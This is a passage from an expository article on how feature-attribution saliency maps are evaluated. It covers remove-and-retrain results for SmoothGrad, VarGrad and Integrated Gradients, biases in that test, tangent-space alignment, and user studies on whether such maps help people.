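2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map.

The original network had an accuracy of 76.68% on ImageNet. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, so most of the drop without retraining must have occurred because the altered images were unlike those the original network was trained on.

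On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, removing the pixels ranked highest by the raw gradient or Integrated Gradients did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averaged, though it needed 15 times as much computation. Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies, fewer than the 50 or so that Smilkov and colleagues found sufficient, but that can't easily explain why averaging made the ranking worse.

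Later experiments on CIFAR-10 also found Integrated Gradients weak on this test. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) remarks that the method did poorly despite satisfying its axioms. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed.

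These results conflict with tests that don't retrain the classifier, such as the one by Muzellec and colleagues, where SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both beat the raw gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, says that evaluations on the same benchmarks still lead to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. The methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between these explanations was below 0.5.

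### Why squared gradients did better

Two relatives of SmoothGrad clearly beat random removal in Hooker and colleagues' tests. Squared SmoothGrad squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies. For each pixel, the three methods have a simple relation:

$$\text{squared SmoothGrad} = (\text{SmoothGrad})^2 + \text{VarGrad}$$

The difference is easiest to see with three pixels whose derivatives behave differently across the copies:

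| Derivative in the noisy copies | SmoothGrad | Squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half +4, half −4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Always +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always −3 | −3 | 9 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks the second pixel first and, if the ranking takes signs into account, the third pixel last. Squared SmoothGrad reverses their order. One likely reason for Squared SmoothGrad's success is that squaring prevents strong effects from cancelling out and strong negative effects from ranking last.

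VarGrad's success is harder to interpret. The method assigns zero to a pixel whose derivative is the same in every copy, however large that derivative is, so every pixel in a linear classifier would get zero. A method that ignores constant derivatives can therefore do well on remove-and-retrain, which suggests that scores on the test depend on something besides finding the pixels to which the classifier is most sensitive.

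Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, think that the test favours blurry maps. To see how much the shape of the holes matters, they removed either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle from photographs of birds. Neither choice uses any information about the classifier, but the retrained networks' accuracy was very different:

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
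|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a whole missing region. This gives a map whose top pixels form solid patches an advantage over a grainy one, even if the patches are in arbitrary places.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the classifier. It improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. On ROAD, a variant of the test meant to avoid some of its flaws, blurring helped in 78 of 81. Some of the improvements were small.

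This could be another reason squared SmoothGrad did well. Where neighbouring pixels have large derivatives of opposite sign, squaring makes them all positive, so the top-ranked pixels are more likely to form a patch. Nobody seems to have measured how much of squared SmoothGrad's lead comes from this.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warns that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map marks a horse perfectly, removing the marked pixels leaves a horse-shaped hole, which the network can learn to recognise. This may put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage in this test, because it multiplies gradients by the image, which often brings out an object's outline.

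Finally, the test measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, not what the original network used. If two pixels always have the same value, removing one doesn't lower the new network's accuracy, even if the original relied on that pixel alone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They compare accuracy at several removal levels so that a sudden drop will show when the last copy of some information has been removed.

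Bordt and colleagues ran remove-and-retrain on MNIST32, and the results fit these doubts. Input × Gradient, the best-aligned method on that dataset, also ranked pixels best of the four saliency methods. But a ranking based on the tangent space alone, which uses the autoencoder but not the classifier, did even better. To produce it, they treated each pixel as a map with a single non-zero entry and computed that map's fraction in tangent space.

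This result could support alignment, since the pixels that vary in realistic ways turned out to be the informative ones. It also gives reason to doubt the test, because the winning ranking would be the same for any classifier. These two interpretations are hard to tell apart on digits, where almost everything that varies in the picture helps to identify the digit.

### Objects that have nothing to do with the label

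If each picture contains an irrelevant object that changes from one picture to the next, those changes are realistic and belong to the tangent space, even though they don't matter for the classification. Bordt and colleagues mention BlockMNIST, from a 2021 paper by Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, as a task where the tangent space would rank pixels badly for this reason. Suppose an image has just two numbers, the brightness of a digit and the brightness of an irrelevant block, and both vary freely. For a classifier that uses only the digit, the correct map is (1, 0) and the map (0, 1) is completely wrong, but both maps have a fraction in tangent space of 1.

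Yona and Greenfeld's other experiments are tests of this kind for the raw gradient. The researchers put two small ImageNet photographs side by side in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from one group of five classes, which included espresso. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on these pairs was about 77% accurate. In the examples shown, its gradient map was positive only on the espresso, while the maps of a random network and a pretrained network without fine-tuning were positive on both photographs.

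The results were similar for digits with an added rectangle or circle. The gradient was on the digit in a network trained to identify the digit, and on the shape in one trained to identify the shape. Noisy gradients can therefore locate what a classifier uses, at least when the choice is between two large regions and people judge a few examples by eye. Choosing between two regions is easier than ranking individual pixels, and the results don't show that SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients would improve on the raw gradient.

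In the experiment by Kim, Seo and colleagues, all three methods gave some attribution to a random patch that was the same in every image. Changing that patch would take an image off the manifold, so a test of alignment with the manifold would count attribution to it as an error. The test would accept attribution to a block that varies between images, although the block doesn't help to identify the class either, so it can detect only one kind of irrelevant attribution.

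### Whether the maps help people

A map could also be useful by helping people predict or influence what a model does. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reviewed the evidence for three popular methods, including SmoothGrad, and concluded that relying on them may be worse than not using them. In the studies it cites, people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random.

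One of these studies tested Integrated Gradients on text rather than images. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident in its classification, while keeping the meaning clear to a human reader. Explanations from Integrated Gradients and LIME didn't help them. Participants did significantly better with the weights of a simple linear model trained to imitate the language model. This may be because those weights describe the model's general behaviour, while a saliency map covers only one input. Images could give a different result, since people can take in a whole map at a glance.

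Asking people how much they trust a map is a poor substitute for such tests, since the students in Bhusal and colleagues' study trusted the most accurate model least.

### Should a map show what real images never test?

Ordinary classifiers respond to changes that real photographs rarely contain. In experiments by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, an attack that made tiny pixel changes reduced a standard vision transformer's accuracy to zero. Anyone studying this weakness has reason to prefer a noisy gradient to a clean map.

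A map that kept only the tangent part of the gradient would leave out directions in which the network can be about three times as sensitive as in any tangent direction. Moving an image a tiny distance $\delta$ along its gradient *g* changes the class score by about $\delta\lVert g\rVert$. The best step of the same length within the tangent space changes it by that amount times the fraction in tangent space, which averages 0.31 for the raw gradient on MNIST32.

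Such directions can matter even without an attacker. In the earlier score $f = 2x + 4z$, *z* is 0 for every real image. If a fault in a new camera shifts *z* by 0.1, the score changes by 0.4, as much as if *x* had changed by 0.2. The full gradient, (2, 4), includes this sensitivity to *z*, which is missing from its tangent part, (2, 0).

Bordt and colleagues take the opposite position, arguing that an attribution with no meaningful relationship to the data is not an explanation, even if the pixels it marks matter greatly to the model. A person who wants to know what distinguishes a 3 from an 8 can't learn it from scattered red and blue spots, even if the spots show the derivatives accurately.

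A technical argument also supports their side. If two networks give the same class score to every image on the manifold, the tangent parts of their gradients must be equal there, because those parts depend only on how the score changes from one real image to the next. The rest of the gradient can be almost anything. A developer could replace $4z$ with $-100z$ without changing the score of any real image. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people can manipulate gradients in this way after training. By Srinivas and Fleuret's argument, part of the gradient may also have no effect on the class probabilities, on or off the manifold.

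This argument supports projecting the raw gradient onto the tangent space more than it supports SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Those two methods average gradients at points far from real images, where the same developer could change the network freely, so their maps may look clean without being any harder to manipulate.

Which map is better depends on the question. To explain why a photograph scored higher than a slightly different real one, (2, 0) is enough, and including the 4 distracts from the explanation. But the 4 is the most important number in the map for predicting what a faulty camera or an attacker could do. A display could show both parts of the gradient side by side at their true relative lengths.
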